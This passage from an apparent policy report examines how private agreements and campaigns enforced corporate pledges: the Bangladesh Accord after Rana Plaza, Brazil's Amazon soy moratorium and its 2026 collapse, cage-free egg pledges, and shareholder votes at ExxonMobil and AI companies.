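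Rana Plaza, an eight-storey building outside Dhaka, housed five garment factories above a bank and shops. Large cracks appeared in the building on 23 April 2013. The bank and shops closed, but factory managers ordered their workers back in the next morning, and the building collapsed, killing at least 1,138 people. Before the collapse, TÜV Rheinland had audited one of the factories, Phantom Apparels, under a scheme run by European retailers, and Bureau Veritas had audited another, New Wave Style, for the Canadian retailer Loblaw.

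The two disasters exposed different faults in the audit system. The auditors at Ali Enterprises in Karachi had to check fire safety and passed the factory anyway, so better auditors might have saved lives there. At Rana Plaza, clients had asked auditors about matters such as child labour, wages and hours, but not whether the building could carry its load. To find that out, the clients would have had to send a structural engineer.

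Who pays the auditor matters most for failures like the one in Karachi. A factory seeking an SA8000 certificate chooses and pays its own inspection firm, as a forest owner does under the FSC. When a brand pays instead, it usually wants to keep a supplier that delivers cheaply and on time. Either way, the auditor's client hopes for a clean report, and the people a false report would hurt have no say in choosing the auditor.

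Economists have measured how this arrangement affects audits in another setting. In the Indian state of Gujarat, Esther Duflo and three colleagues randomly divided several hundred polluting plants into two groups. Plants in one group kept hiring their own environmental auditors. For the other group, the researchers assigned the auditors, paid them from a common fund and had some of their readings checked. The assigned auditors were 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a plant met the pollution limit, and their plants went on to pollute less. Because the researchers changed several things at once, the experiment does not show how much the change in payment alone contributed.

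### The contract of 2013

Unions and labour groups had proposed a binding safety agreement for Bangladesh before Rana Plaza collapsed. It needed four brands to take effect, but by the end of 2012 only PVH, which owns Calvin Klein, and the German retailer Tchibo had signed. Three weeks after the collapse, the global union federations IndustriALL and UNI met the brands again, and 43 companies from 13 countries signed the Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh, according to IndustriALL's *Thirteen years on* (2026). Campaigners had collected over a million petition signatures. The disaster clearly did most to change the brands' minds, since the campaigners had asked for nearly the same thing a year earlier and failed. But the brands were in a hurry in May 2013, and they signed the unions' draft rather than a weaker one because it was ready.

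The Accord differed from the usual audit at almost every point:

| | Usual audit | Accord |
|---|---|---|
| Who pays the inspector | The factory or one brand | All the brands, in proportion to their orders |
| Who appoints the inspector | Whoever pays | A committee with equal numbers of brand and union members |
| What the inspector checks | Pay, hours, workers' ages, visible hazards | Fire, electrical and structural safety |
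| Who sees the report | The client | Anyone |
| What follows if a factory refuses repairs | Each brand decides for itself | Every brand in the Accord must stop buying |
| What follows if a brand breaks its word | Perhaps bad publicity | Unions can take it to binding arbitration |

The industry still paid for the inspections, but no single factory or brand could dismiss an engineer whose findings it disliked. Brands also had to offer prices or loans that let suppliers afford the repairs. Publishing the reports probably also helped. Factories in Cambodia complied better with a set of basic labour standards after an inspection programme there resumed publishing its results, although the worst factories did not improve.

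The duty to stop buying matters because a factory usually sells to several brands. Suppose a hypothetical factory earns $125,000 a year in profit from each of four brands and needs repairs that cost $300,000. If only one brand threatens to leave, the factory loses less that year by letting it go than by making the repairs. If all four must leave together, refusing to make the repairs would cost the factory $500,000 that year, so it makes them. Brands also gain from acting together, for the same reason as the banks that signed the Equator Principles.

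Walmart, Gap and Target, among the largest buyers, stayed out of the Accord and joined a separate group, the Alliance for Bangladesh Worker Safety, which had 29 members and no union among its signatories. American retailers had objected to the Accord's legal liability, which is some evidence that they took its arbitration clause seriously.

The unions used the clause in 2016 to bring claims against two brands before tribunals at the Permanent Court of Arbitration in The Hague. They argued that the brands had neither made their suppliers meet the repair deadlines nor helped them pay for the repairs. Both brands settled. The second agreed in January 2018 to pay $2.3 million, including $2 million for repairs at more than 150 factories and the rest for a union fund. The terms kept both companies' names secret, so the unions got the money without damaging the brands' reputations. The unions could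 enforce the agreement by filing a claim instead of restarting a campaign.

### What the Accord changed

Engineers have carried out over 48,000 inspections under the Accord and its successors, and IndustriALL says 81 per cent of repairs are complete. The programme covers more than 2,000 factories in Bangladesh, which employ about 2.5 million of the country's more than 4 million garment workers. In an April 2026 notice, the International Accord admits that hundreds of factories have not finished their repairs. These are long delays for a programme that has been inspecting factories for thirteen years, and the threat that brands will stop buying has evidently not been enough to make every owner finish the work.

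These figures come from the unions and the organisation that runs the programme, but outsiders can check them against published reports, which they could not do with Nike's audits before 2005. The programme's effect on deaths is harder to establish. Bangladesh has not had another factory disaster on the scale of Rana Plaza, but such collapses were rare before 2013 as well. The repairs are better evidence, because engineers know that sprinklers and strengthened columns make a building safer, and inspectors can check whether they are there.

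*The effects of international scrutiny on manufacturing workers* (Bossavie, Cho and Heath, 2023) used national surveys to compare Bangladeshi garment workers after the Rana Plaza collapse with a "synthetic control", a mix of other industries used to estimate what would have happened to garment workers without the collapse. Working conditions improved. However, Bossavie and colleagues reported in a 2020 summary of their results that women's wages rose at first but fell in the longer run, and that workers became less likely to have a formal contract.

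The estimate reflects everything that changed after the disaster, so it is weak evidence of the Accord's own effect. The government raised the monthly minimum wage for garment workers from 3,000 to 5,300 taka at the end of 2013, which probably explains the early rise, and inflation then eroded it. Foreign buyers also became less willing to let suppliers subcontract to small factories. Some factories may have recovered the cost of repairs by holding down pay, but the study was not designed to show that.

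The Accord never set wages, and workers are still fighting over them. In November 2026 they were demanding 30,000 taka a month, up from 12,500, and the unrest had closed 147 factories, according to The Straits Times' *Bangladesh garment-makers threaten to quit wage talks* (2026). The new wage was 17,000 taka, and Hossain's *Will garment workers return to factories after Tk 17,000 wage decision?* (2026) asked whether that would end the protests.

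Bangladesh's garment industry kept growing under the new rules, although some buyers left. Its annual exports were worth about $28 billion when VoxEU, a website for economists, published an account of the reforms, and are worth about $38 billion now. Critics had warned early on that the rules would drive business away. *Bangladesh's garment workers and the problem of unintended consequences*, from the IEA, a free-market think tank in London, lists multinationals leaving the country among the results of the outcry. The smallest factories are more likely than the industry as a whole to have lost out, as they did in Indonesia.

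### The state's own inspectors

Bangladeshi factory owners and ministers objected that foreign companies and unions had set up an inspectorate in Bangladesh and bypassed the government's own. The government's service was very weak, with fewer than 20 inspectors for all of Dhaka district in 2012. But the objection has some merit, because engineers who work for foreign brands go only where those brands buy. In October 2025, at least 16 people trapped by locked exits died in a fire at a garment factory and chemical warehouse in Mirpur, a part of Dhaka. As far as the International Accord knew, none of its members bought from the factory, so its engineers had no reason to inspect it.

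Private enforcement can also support the law. In 2013 Bangladesh required factories to set up safety committees of workers and managers, and many factories ignored the rule. The International Growth Centre's *Improving labour standards* describes an experiment in which the Alliance, a group of foreign buyers, enforced the rule at a randomly chosen half of a group of factories and left the others for later. More factories in the first half complied, and safety improved slightly, mostly in factories that were already well managed.

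In July 2026, Bangladesh's state inspectors halted production at three garment factories over building safety (Singsit, 2026, *DIFE halts production at three garment factories over safety concerns*). This weakens the objection that the Accord would leave the government with nothing to do, although we cannot know whether Bangladesh would have built a stronger inspection service sooner without the Accord.

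Factory owners took their complaint to court, and for a time in 2018 it looked as if the Accord would have to leave Bangladesh. In May 2019 its leaders agreed with the factory owners' association to hand the work to a new national body, the RMG (ready-made garment) Sustainability Council (UNI Global Union, *Brands commit to long-term future and expansion of International Accord*). The council took over in June 2020, and factory owners sit on its board with brands and unions. This gave the inspected companies a say in the inspections, which they did not have under the 2013 design.

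Unions feared that the brands' binding duties would disappear in the handover, according to FashionUnited's *Bangladesh Accord extended by three months*. The two sides extended the old contract by three months in May 2021, within a day of its lapsing, as The World's *‘Just a respite’* (2021) reports. The new agreement that August kept arbitration, with an optional faster procedure. Only 77 brands had joined when it took effect, but the number rose to 199 by October 2023 and has since reached 300, the most for any version of the Accord. It grew partly because brands that buy from Pakistan can now join a similar programme there.

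Workers have filed over 4,000 safety complaints with the council and its predecessor. The council was due to start accepting complaints about pay, overtime and contracts in November 2025. By February 2026 the International Accord had put that expansion on hold, and the council's board is now due to introduce it in stages, starting with selected factories.

The current International Accord took effect in November 2023 for three years and renews automatically for another three. A separate agreement covering inspections in Bangladesh expires on 31 December 2026, and in April the brands and unions were preparing to negotiate its renewal. Atle Høie, IndustriALL's general secretary, said then that brands might treat the talks as "an opportunity to water it down".

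## Pledges by large buyers: Brazilian soy and cage-free eggs

The Bangladesh Accord had force partly because it required every brand to stop buying from factories that refused repairs. Seven years earlier, grain traders in Brazil had made a similar agreement about soy, but it had no arbitration and no contract that outsiders could enforce. The soy agreement lasted almost twenty years, until Brazilian states made membership expensive.

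### The soy moratorium

Most Amazon soy becomes animal feed, so shoppers never see it on a shelf. In May 2006 Greenpeace published a report linking three American grain traders, Cargill, Bunge and ADM, to the clearing of millions of hectares of rainforest. Greenpeace also targeted McDonald's, whose European restaurants sold chicken raised on the soy, and sent activists dressed as chickens into its British branches. McDonald's and several European retailers then pressed the traders to change.

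By July 2006 the soy traders' two trade associations, whose members bought about 90 per cent of the soy grown in the Amazon, had announced a two-year ban on buying soy from newly cleared land there. They renewed this moratorium every year or two until 2016, when they extended it indefinitely. The cut-off date for clearing was at first July 2006 but later became July 2008, to match a date in Brazil's Forest Code.

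The traders gave up little by making the pledge. Rausch, Gibbs and their coauthors estimated that farmers could still plant soy on between 9.7 and 15 million hectares cleared before the cut-off. The traders could therefore keep buying more soy every year without relying on newly cleared forest, much as Home Depot could sell other wood.

A working group of traders, environmental groups and government agencies enforced the ban. Each year it commissioned maps of soy fields in every Amazon municipality with a sizeable crop, usually more than 5,000 hectares. Analysts compared these with the government's satellite record of deforestation to find soy on land cleared since the cut-off date. They then used a public register of rural properties, and sometimes field visits, to find out whose land it was. The group listed the offending farms, and traders had to check the list before buying. Rausch reports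 in *Brazil's Amazon Soy Moratorium* that the monitored area covered 98 per cent of Amazon soy in the 2018/19 season, by the working group's own estimate.

### How much forest it saved

In *Brazil's Soy Moratorium*, Gibbs, Rausch and colleagues (2015) found that nearly 30 per cent of soy expansion in the Amazon replaced forest in the two years before the moratorium. By 2014 the share was about 1 per cent, although the soy area had grown by 1.3 million hectares. In the Cerrado, the savanna to the south and east where the moratorium did not apply, 11 to 23 per cent of each year's expansion still replaced natural vegetation.

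They also compared how well farmers obeyed the moratorium with how well they obeyed the law. In Mato Grosso, the state that grew 85 per cent of Amazon soy, at least 627 soy farms cleared forest illegally during the moratorium, but traders excluded only 115 for breaking its rules. Part of the gap arose because the moratorium covered only the fields where soy grew, so a farmer could clear forest elsewhere on the property for cattle and keep selling soy.

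A before-and-after comparison cannot show how much the moratorium itself achieved. The government had begun a crackdown on deforestation in 2004, and clearing was already falling when the traders signed. Heilmayr, Rausch and colleagues (2020), in *Brazil’s Amazon Soy Moratorium reduced deforestation*, tried to separate the two. They followed a grid of forested points from 2002 to 2016 and used a "triple-differences" design, which compares changes over time across two boundaries. The moratorium stopped at the edge of the Amazon biome, and it mattered most on land where soy can grow. Write Δ for the change in the yearly deforestation rate after 2006, and mark soy-suitable land S, unsuitable land N, the Amazon A and the Cerrado C. The estimate is

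(Δ<sub>S,A</sub> − Δ<sub>N,A</sub>) − (Δ<sub>S,C</sub> − Δ<sub>N,C</sub>).

Comparing soy-suitable with unsuitable land within the Amazon removes the effect of anything that slowed clearing across the whole region, such as stricter policing. Subtracting the same comparison for the Cerrado removes the effect of anything that changed clearing on soy land everywhere, such as a fall in soy prices. Deforestation fell by 0.98 percentage points more on suitable land than on unsuitable land in the Amazon, and by 0.42 points more in the Cerrado, a difference of about 0.56 points. The full model, which estimates everything together, gives 0.66 points a year, with a margin of error of 0.32.

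The soy moratorium prevented an estimated 18,000 square kilometres of deforestation over ten years, an area about the size of Kuwait, with a margin of error from 9,000 to 27,000. Deforestation on the land at risk was about 35 per cent lower than it would have been without the moratorium. The moratorium accounts for only a quarter of the fall in clearing on that land since the early 2000s.

The effect also depended on enforcement. Clearing fell most where the working group monitored farms and owners had registered their property, and did not fall significantly where neither was true. Heilmayr and colleagues warn that causation may run both ways, since farmers who wanted to sell to the traders had a reason to register.

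Some of the clearing may have moved elsewhere. Heilmayr and colleagues found no sign of this near the edge of the Amazon but could not rule out effects further away. In *Reviver a Moratória da Soja*, de Oliveira, Fearnside and Börner (2026) describe one route, in which ranchers sold or leased pasture to soy farmers and used the money to buy and clear cheap land in remote areas.

Growers dispute the whole result. In April 2026, the soy producers' association Aprosoja brought to a Supreme Court hearing a study arguing that the pact had not reduced deforestation at all (Repórter Brasil, 2026). Academics who read the study for the news site found faults in its methods. The estimates by Heilmayr and colleagues are more convincing, because their design deals directly with the obvious rival explanations and clearing fell where the pact was enforced. But the evidence comes from a small group of researchers.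 Rausch and Gibbs worked on both the 2015 and 2020 studies, and on a 2026 article defending the pact that the environmental group WWF-Switzerland funded.

### How the moratorium came apart

Brazil's Forest Code lets a landowner in the Amazon clear 20 per cent of a property, while the moratorium allowed no clearing. Growers had long complained that foreign companies were holding them to a rule no Brazilian legislature had passed, and from 2024 their allies in state politics began to act on the complaint.

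That year Mato Grosso passed a law against the traders' policies. Brazil's Supreme Court, the STF (2025), summarised the arguments in a challenge to the law. The petitioners said it denies tax incentives and public land to agricultural companies whose purchasing policies avoid recently deforested areas. The state replied that companies could still join any agreement they liked and that it was only choosing whom to subsidise. A justice suspended the law in December 2024. Four months later he allowed its central article to take effect from 1 January 2026, according to the vote of another justice, Fachin (2025).

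The competition authority, CADE, also challenged the moratorium. In August 2025 its investigators suspended the agreement and began a cartel inquiry, but a federal court reversed the suspension a week later. On 30 September CADE's councillors voted 4–2 to postpone the suspension until January 2026, as Mongabay's *Brazil soy deal that curbs Amazon deforestation to be suspended in 2026* (2025) reports. The Supreme Court then froze all the cases while it considered the state laws.

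On 5 January 2026, four days after the Mato Grosso law took effect and before the ruling, the traders' main association, ABIOVE, announced that it was leaving the moratorium. Brasil de Fato's *Brazil’s agribusiness giants quit Soy Moratorium, raising deforestation risks in the Amazon* (2026) names Bunge, Cargill and Amaggi among the companies giving up their commitments. Between 2019 and 2024, the traders received 4.7 billion reais (about $890 million) from the incentives at stake, or roughly $150 million a year, according to Machado da Costa's *STF julga regra que tirou tradings com R$ 4,7 bilhões da Moratória* (2026).

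Baron and Diermeier's rule also explains why the traders dropped their promise. In 2006 they could keep their European customers by giving up very little. Twenty years later the same promise cost them $150 million a year more, and they evidently expected to lose less than that if customers punished them for dropping it.

On 12 August 2026 the Supreme Court ruled that both the moratorium and the state laws against it were constitutional. *Brazil Supreme Court upholds laws that led to downfall of Amazon soy* (Sá Pessoa, 2026) reports that ABIOVE welcomed the ruling but spoke of the pact in the past tense, and that Mato Grosso's growers promised to fight any replacement. The court also ended every pending case about the moratorium (O Tempo, *STF extingue processos sobre Moratória da Soja na Justiça e Cade*, 2026), and CADE had closed its inquiry by 21 August (MLex, *Brazil’s CADE closes Soy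 Moratorium cartel probe after Supreme Court ruling*, 2026). At the end of 2026, traders may lawfully run a moratorium, but most have left the existing one, and a state may impose a financial cost on those that rejoin.

*The rise and fall of the Amazon Soy Moratorium* (Rausch, Reis and colleagues, 2026) estimates that the pact's end will add 1.4 million hectares of deforestation over the next decade, give or take 0.67 million. The forecast extends the 2020 estimate, so it is subject to the same uncertainty and assumes that the pact would have stayed as effective as it was in its first ten years. Most of the departing companies still say publicly that they will reduce deforestation in their supply chains. According to its challengers, the Mato Grosso law applies to a company's own purchasing policy as well as to joint ones, so a trader that acts on such a promise could lose its incentives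 too.

### The competition-law argument

A single trader can refuse a farmer's soy for almost any reason, and the farmer can sell to someone else. Competition authorities worry when rivals refuse together, because a farmer turned away by the buyers of 90 per cent of a crop has few places left to sell. Buyers who already coordinate could also use the same meetings to hold down prices. All About Feed's *Brazil soy pact overturned* reports that CADE's investigators accused 30 exporters and two trade associations of forming a cartel. According to Senado Federal's *Notas Taquigráficas* (2026), a speaker at a Senate hearing in May 2026 said the reasoning was that the traders had imposed conditions of purchase and shut suppliers out.

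Aprosoja's Mato Grosso branch estimated that the traders were excluding soy from 4,000 properties, 3.5 per cent of the state's farms. The farmers with the strongest complaint were those who cleared land between 2008 and 2012, before the current Forest Code took effect. The AgriBiz reports that growers complained the moratorium burdened them unfairly, since the code accepts some of that clearing.

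Rausch and colleagues argue that there was no cartel because they found no systematic difference between the prices farmers received where the moratorium applied and in nearby places where it did not. This is better evidence against price-fixing than against exclusion, because shutting out a small number of farms would hardly change the average price. Their land figures are better evidence on exclusion. Only about 739,000 hectares of soy-suitable land became available when the pact ended, counting land that owners had cleared legally after 2008, and most of that is on properties that grow no soy. Existing soy farms could still legally clear about 60,000 hectares of forest, less than 1 per cent of the soy area. If these figures are right, the moratorium cost active soy farmers very little, and the main losers were people who hoped to clear forest and sell the land.

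The soy traders had the same reason to act together as the clothing brands in the Accord. In the Cerrado, where separate company pledges cover less than half of soy exports, farmers with newly cleared land can sell to traders that have made no pledge. The moratorium's wide coverage made it effective but also made it look like a cartel, and AI developers who agree to hold back together could face the same objection.

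Brazil's constitution protects both free competition and the environment as principles of economic life, as a paper on the federal government's site, gov.br, points out. The constitution gives no formula for weighing one against the other. De Oliveira and colleagues argue that CADE, by attacking a private agreement, implied that only the state may protect forests. CADE never reached a final decision on whether the moratorium was a cartel, because the Supreme Court ended the inquiry first.

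Mano, in *Brazil regulator suspends soy moratorium, orders probe of exporters*, reports that CADE's interim order told the exporters to stop collecting and sharing commercially sensitive information about farmers and to withdraw what they had published about the pact. Much of that information had let outsiders check whether the exporters kept their pledge.

### How the egg campaigns won their pledges

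Egg buyers made their pledges individually, so competition authorities had no joint agreement to object to. Campaigners also made a simpler demand, asking food companies to stop buying eggs from hens in conventional cages, which give each bird less floor space than a sheet of printer paper.

The Humane League, a US animal-welfare group whose methods some AI safety advocates want to copy, usually began by writing privately to a company to ask for a public pledge with a deadline. If the company refused, the group campaigned against that company alone, with petitions, protests and advertisements, until the company gave in. It then approached a competitor and pointed to the pledge it had just won. Mercy For Animals worked in much the same way, while the Humane Society of the United States, now called Humane World for Animals, relied more on negotiation.

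The catering firms Sodexo, Compass and Aramark made cage-free pledges in early 2015. That September McDonald's, which bought about two billion eggs a year in the United States, pledged to stop using eggs from caged hens there within ten years. Kroger and Walmart followed in the spring of 2016, with 2025 deadlines. Truthout's *Corporate Cage-Free Commitments Are Only Meaningful With Accountability* counted over 400 companies that had promised to complete the switch to cage-free eggs by 2026 or earlier.

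Each pledge made the next one easier to get. Once McDonald's had pledged, a rival chain could no longer say that cage-free eggs were impractical at that scale, and it risked becoming the protesters' only target. Eggs are also a small part of a restaurant's spending. And the companies were promising to switch a decade later, which was much easier than actually switching.

A hypothetical chain uses 100 million eggs a year and would pay 4 cents more for each cage-free egg, or $4 million a year. At a discount rate of 8 per cent, paying that every year from now on has a present cost of $50 million. Starting nine years later reduces the present cost to $25 million. If the managers also think there is an even chance that nobody will hold them to the pledge, the expected cost is $12.5 million. A campaign that could not threaten $50 million of harm might still threaten $12.5 million, and so win the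 pledge. When the deadline arrives, though, the company faces the full $4 million a year, and the campaigners need a new threat to make it comply.

### Kept, missed and abandoned pledges

Campaign groups therefore put a lot of effort into following up on pledges. The Open Wing Alliance, an international coalition that The Humane League set up, reports every year on how many pledges companies have kept. Betts (2025) announced that by July 2025 companies had fulfilled 92 per cent of the pledges with deadlines of 2024 or earlier, up from 89 per cent the year before.

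That is a high figure for voluntary promises, but it overstates the campaigns' success in several ways. A reader of the announcement pointed out that the figure counts companies, so a small hotel group has the same weight as a supermarket chain. It also includes pledges that companies kept late. More important, it stops just before the 2025 deadlines, which many of the largest American buyers had chosen. The coalition also relies heavily on companies' own reports.

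Faunalytics' *Tactics In Practice* cites an average of 6.57 years for leading US restaurants and convenience stores to switch to cage-free eggs, excluding those still trying. It adds that many companies took their deadlines from campaigners or from each other without working out how long the change would take.

The Humane League also rates American companies by name. In the 2026 ratings of food manufacturers, Hershey had used only cage-free eggs since 2022 and Campbell's since 2025 (Ohlemeier, 2026, *As Cage-Free Egg Supply Peaks, New Report Highlights Manufacturers Risking Brand Trust*). Land O'Lakes, HP Hood and Flowers Foods had removed their cage-free policies and stopped reporting. The Humane League counts not reporting as a failure in itself, which is sensible because outsiders cannot inspect a company's egg purchases.

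Supermarkets have had particular trouble meeting cage-free pledges. Humane World for Animals' *Kroger breaks its promise on animal welfare* reports that Kroger missed its 2025 deadline. In June 2026 The Humane League stepped up its campaign against Harris Teeter, a chain that Kroger owns (*Kroger-Owned Premium Grocer, Harris Teeter, Faces National Pressure and Public Accountability Campaign*, 2026). A restaurant can include the few extra cents for cage-free eggs in the price of a breakfast, but a grocery shopper who sees two cartons side by side may well pick the cheaper one.

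Other companies have narrowed their promises by region. LiveNews.co.nz's *Asia Left Behind* (2026), a campaigners' press release, lists ten multinationals that had promised to use only cage-free eggs worldwide by 2025 but had not confirmed by November 2026 that they did so in Asia. Unilever reports that 100 per cent of its eggs are cage-free in Europe and North America but, for 2023, 7 per cent in Asia and Oceania, and it has said it will end its global commitment. Kraft Heinz now promises cage-free eggs only in North America and Europe. Sodexo, one of the first companies to agree to campaigners' demands in 2015, has extended its deadline to as late as 2035 in some countries. Mukha's *Company Perspectives On Cage-Free Egg Commitments In China* (2026) finds that most companies have not kept their 2025 promises in China.

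### Pledges or state laws?

About 48 per cent of American hens were cage-free in May 2026, up from 10 per cent a decade earlier, according to BriefGlance's *Cage-Free Divide* (2026). In a national flock of roughly 300 million, that rise of 38 percentage points is more than 110 million birds. Sources disagree about the starting point, though the rise is large on any of their figures. The Humane League's *New Report Eggsposés Urgency for U.S. Restaurants to Honor Cage-Free Egg Commitments* gives 10.5 per cent for 2014 and Truthout about 5 per cent, perhaps because some counts leave out organic flocks.

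Companies' pledges were only one cause of the shift to cage-free eggs. Voters in Massachusetts in 2016 and California in 2018 approved bans on selling eggs from caged hens, and other states followed. The Humane League's *Did These Companies Keep Their Promises?* (2026) counts ten states that ban producing or selling such eggs, and BriefGlance counts eleven. A sales ban also affects farmers in other states, since an Iowa farmer who wants to sell eggs in Los Angeles has to keep the hens out of cages.

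No study seems to separate the effect of the laws from that of the pledges, but a rough estimate is possible. The seven states with sales bans in force, California, Massachusetts, Washington, Oregon, Colorado, Michigan and Nevada, hold about 23 per cent of the US population. If people there eat as many eggs as the national average and the bans cover every egg, the laws require about 23 per cent of the flock to be cage-free. Around a tenth of those hens would have been cage-free anyway, so the laws could explain about 21 points of the 38-point rise, or a little over half. The true share may be lower, since the bans generally exempt eggs baked into other foods, or higher, if national chains found it simpler to buy one kind of egg everywhere.

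The remainder is still large, and the hotel chains' figures suggest that pledges account for some of it. IHG says that 99.2 per cent of its US hotels met its cage-free commitment in 2025, although most states have no ban. It reported zero for Greater China, where it made the same pledge but no law requires cage-free eggs. Campaigners are also weaker there and cage-free eggs harder to find, so the law is not the only difference. Marriott reports that 59 per cent of its egg spending at the properties it manages in Greater China went on cage-free eggs, so a pledge can have some effect without a law.

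The laws and the pledges also helped each other. The same groups campaigned for both, and a farmer who has already paid to rebuild barns for McDonald's has less reason to oppose a cage ban and some reason to welcome one that makes competitors do the same.

### Checking the promises, and paying for them

Outsiders could check the soy pledge far more easily than the cage-free egg pledges. Anyone with the skill could compare satellite images with the property register, and scientists who were not party to the agreement did. Campaigners can look at egg cartons in a supermarket, but they can't tell which eggs went into a loaf of bread. For manufacturers and caterers, they mostly rely on the company's own cage-free percentage, if it publishes one.

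The soy pledge was easier to check than the cage-free egg pledges, yet it collapsed faster when it became expensive. The state law raised the cost for all the large traders on the same day, and the association through which they had joined withdrew them all at once. Greenpeace could still identify exactly which fields were new, but it could not make up a loss of $150 million a year.

Egg costs rose too, as bird flu killed tens of millions of American hens and the average price of a dozen eggs passed $6 in March 2025. Nevada suspended its cage-free law for some months, but The Humane League says that no state has repealed one. In October 2026 a judge dismissed a Trump administration lawsuit over cage-free eggs (Humane World for Animals' *Judge dismisses Trump administration’s lawsuit on cage-free eggs*). Companies that abandoned their pledges did so separately, often by deleting a web page,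 and mostly kept their promises in markets where cage-free eggs were already plentiful. These withdrawals were slower and less visible than the soy traders' exit, and campaigners could still put pressure on individual companies.

Rausch and colleagues propose replacing the moratorium with a public list of farms with no deforestation since 2008. A 2023 decree already allows the environment ministry to publish such a list. Each trader could consult it on its own, without sharing data about farmers with its rivals. That would meet much of CADE's objection, but a trader that used the list in Mato Grosso could still lose its tax incentives.

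## Shareholder votes: ExxonMobil, then the AI companies

The egg and soy campaigners threatened companies' sales. Shareholders elect the directors, so they can also threaten to vote them out. In 2021 a tiny investment fund did this at ExxonMobil, the largest American oil company, and won.

### How Engine No. 1 won three seats

Engine No. 1, a fund that the investor Chris James founded in 2020, owned about $40 million of Exxon stock, or roughly 0.02 per cent of the company. In December 2020 it put forward four candidates for Exxon's twelve-member board. Exxon was about to report a loss of $22 billion for the year, and its shares had long lagged its rivals'. Engine No. 1 argued that Exxon had overspent on projects with poor returns, had too few directors who knew the energy business and had no credible plan for a world that buys less oil. These arguments gave investors a reason to vote for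 its candidates whether they cared about the climate or only about money.

Unlike most shareholder proposals, a contested election binds the company. There are more candidates than seats, and those with the most votes become directors even if the board opposes them. At Exxon, 16 candidates competed for 12 seats. Shareholders voted on 26 May 2021 and elected three of Engine No. 1's nominees, though the third win wasn't confirmed until the final count a week later.

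The challenger has to pay for its own campaign. Engine No. 1 reportedly spent about $12.5 million sending out its own voting cards and lobbying large investors for months. To recover that from its Exxon stake alone, it needed the shares to rise by about 31 per cent. They rose by more than that before the vote, largely because oil prices recovered, but few campaign groups could make such a bet. Since 2022 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American stock markets, has required each side's card to list all the candidates, which makes it easier for investors to support only one or two challengers.

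Engine No. 1 won because much larger investors agreed with it. BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street, which mainly run funds that track a stock index, together held about a fifth of Exxon's shares. BlackRock voted for three of the four challengers, and the other two backed some of them. Large public pension funds in California and New York also supported the campaign. An index fund cannot sell Exxon while Exxon is in the index, so voting is one of the few ways it can influence the company.

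### What Exxon did next

In January 2022 Exxon said it aimed for net-zero emissions from its own operations by 2050. This target excludes emissions from burning the fuel it sells, which are most of the total. Its capital and exploration spending rose from about $17 billion in 2021 to about $28 billion in 2024. It bought Pioneer Natural Resources, a Texas shale producer, for roughly $60 billion, and its output grew from the equivalent of 3.7 million barrels of oil a day in 2021 to 4.7 million in 2025. At the end of 2025 it cut its planned spending on lower-emission projects up to 2030 from $30 billion to $20 billion.

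Exxon might have pumped even more without the new directors. In 2018 it planned to produce about 5 million barrels a day by 2025. But it shelved that plan in 2020, when the pandemic cut demand and before Engine No. 1 appeared, so the fund can't claim much credit for the lower output. Oil prices jumped after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, and three of twelve directors could hardly have stopped the company from responding. Engine No. 1 had also asked for better returns and a long-term plan, not a cut in production. Investors who voted for its candidates to improve returns have little reason to complain, but those who wanted less oil got almost nothing.

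The new directors did not make Exxon friendlier to shareholder activists. In January 2024 it sued two activist shareholders, the investment firm Arjuna Capital and the Dutch group Follow This, over their proposal that it cut emissions faster. They withdrew the proposal, but Sustainable Investor reported that Exxon continued its case against Arjuna even after the firm promised never to file such a proposal there again. A judge dismissed the suit that June. By then Arjuna was leading the first shareholder proposals on generative AI.

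### What shareholder pressure changes elsewhere

Shareholder proposals have a better record at getting companies to publish information. Flammer, Toffel and Viswanathan (2021), in *Shareholder Activism and Firms' Voluntary Disclosure of Climate Change Risks*, studied large American companies at a time when no rule specifically required them to disclose these risks. Companies disclosed more after shareholders filed environmental proposals, especially when long-term institutional investors filed them. Investors also valued the companies more highly after they disclosed.

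Activists may pick companies that were going to disclose more anyway. The researchers controlled for many differences between companies, but nobody assigned the proposals at random. They measured disclosure, and a company can describe its climate risks fully and go on taking them.

Investors apply much of the pressure in private. *Active Ownership* (Dimson, Karakaş and Li, 2015) examined 2,152 attempts by one large asset manager to persuade 613 American companies to change their environmental, social or governance practices. The manager succeeded in 18 per cent of these attempts, typically after about a year and a half. Share prices rose after successes and did not fall after failures, so an investor seems to lose little by asking.

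A filer can also withdraw a proposal in return for a concession, but such bargains have become rarer. *2026 Proxy Season Review* (Marchis-Mouren and Lapore, 2026) reports that filers withdrew 21 per cent of proposals in the first half of 2024 and 11 per cent in the first half of 2026 across the Russell 3000, an index of most large and medium-sized American companies. ISS STOXX's *2026 U.S. Proxy Season in Focus* (2026) suggests that companies are less willing to negotiate because they expect environmental and social proposals to lose badly.

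### What investors have asked the AI companies for

Most shareholder proposals to AI companies are requests for a report. In December 2023 Arjuna led a proposal that Microsoft report on the risk that generative AI would spread misinformation, and it got 21 per cent of the vote at the annual meeting (Fortune, 2024). Two months later a request that Apple publish a report on its use of AI got 37.5 per cent. At Microsoft's meeting in December 2024, about 36 per cent of votes supported a proposal from the National Legal and Policy Center, a conservative group, for a report on the data the company uses to train AI.

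Arjuna and its allies took the misinformation proposal to Meta and Alphabet in 2024, asking each company to assess the dangers every year, describe its plans to deal with them and measure whether the plans worked. Open MIC's *2024 Shareholder Votes Send Strong Message to Meta and Alphabet* (2024) puts support at 56.3 per cent at Meta and 45.7 per cent at Alphabet, excluding the founders' special shares and those of a small group of insiders. With those shares included, both proposals lost. Open MIC, a nonprofit that organises shareholders on technology, had filed the proposals, so it had an interest in the higher figures.

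No AI proposal has since come close to a majority on either count. The table shows the results, in per cent, at the three companies that hold their meetings in May and June. A cell is empty where there was no vote or no comparable figure.

| Company | What investors asked for | 2025 | 2026 | 2026, without founder-class shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet | A report on oversight of the data used to train AI | 12.3 | 12.2 | 37.6 |
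| Alphabet | A report on the risks of AI-generated misinformation | | 9.3 | 28.6 |
| Alphabet | A plan for meeting climate goals as data centres grow | 8.2 | 7.3 | 22.6 |
| Alphabet | A report on gaps in the control of users' and cloud customers' data | | 6.0 | 18.5 |
| Alphabet | AI oversight written into the audit committee's charter | | 3.7 | 11.5 |
| Alphabet | A report on water use and AI | | 1.5 | 4.6 |
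| Alphabet | An independent study of how AI-driven advertising affects human rights | 14.3 | | |
| Alphabet | An independent report on checks against military and surveillance misuse by customers | 4.5 | | |
| Meta | A report on oversight of the data used to train AI | 9.9 | 10.2 | 32.9 |
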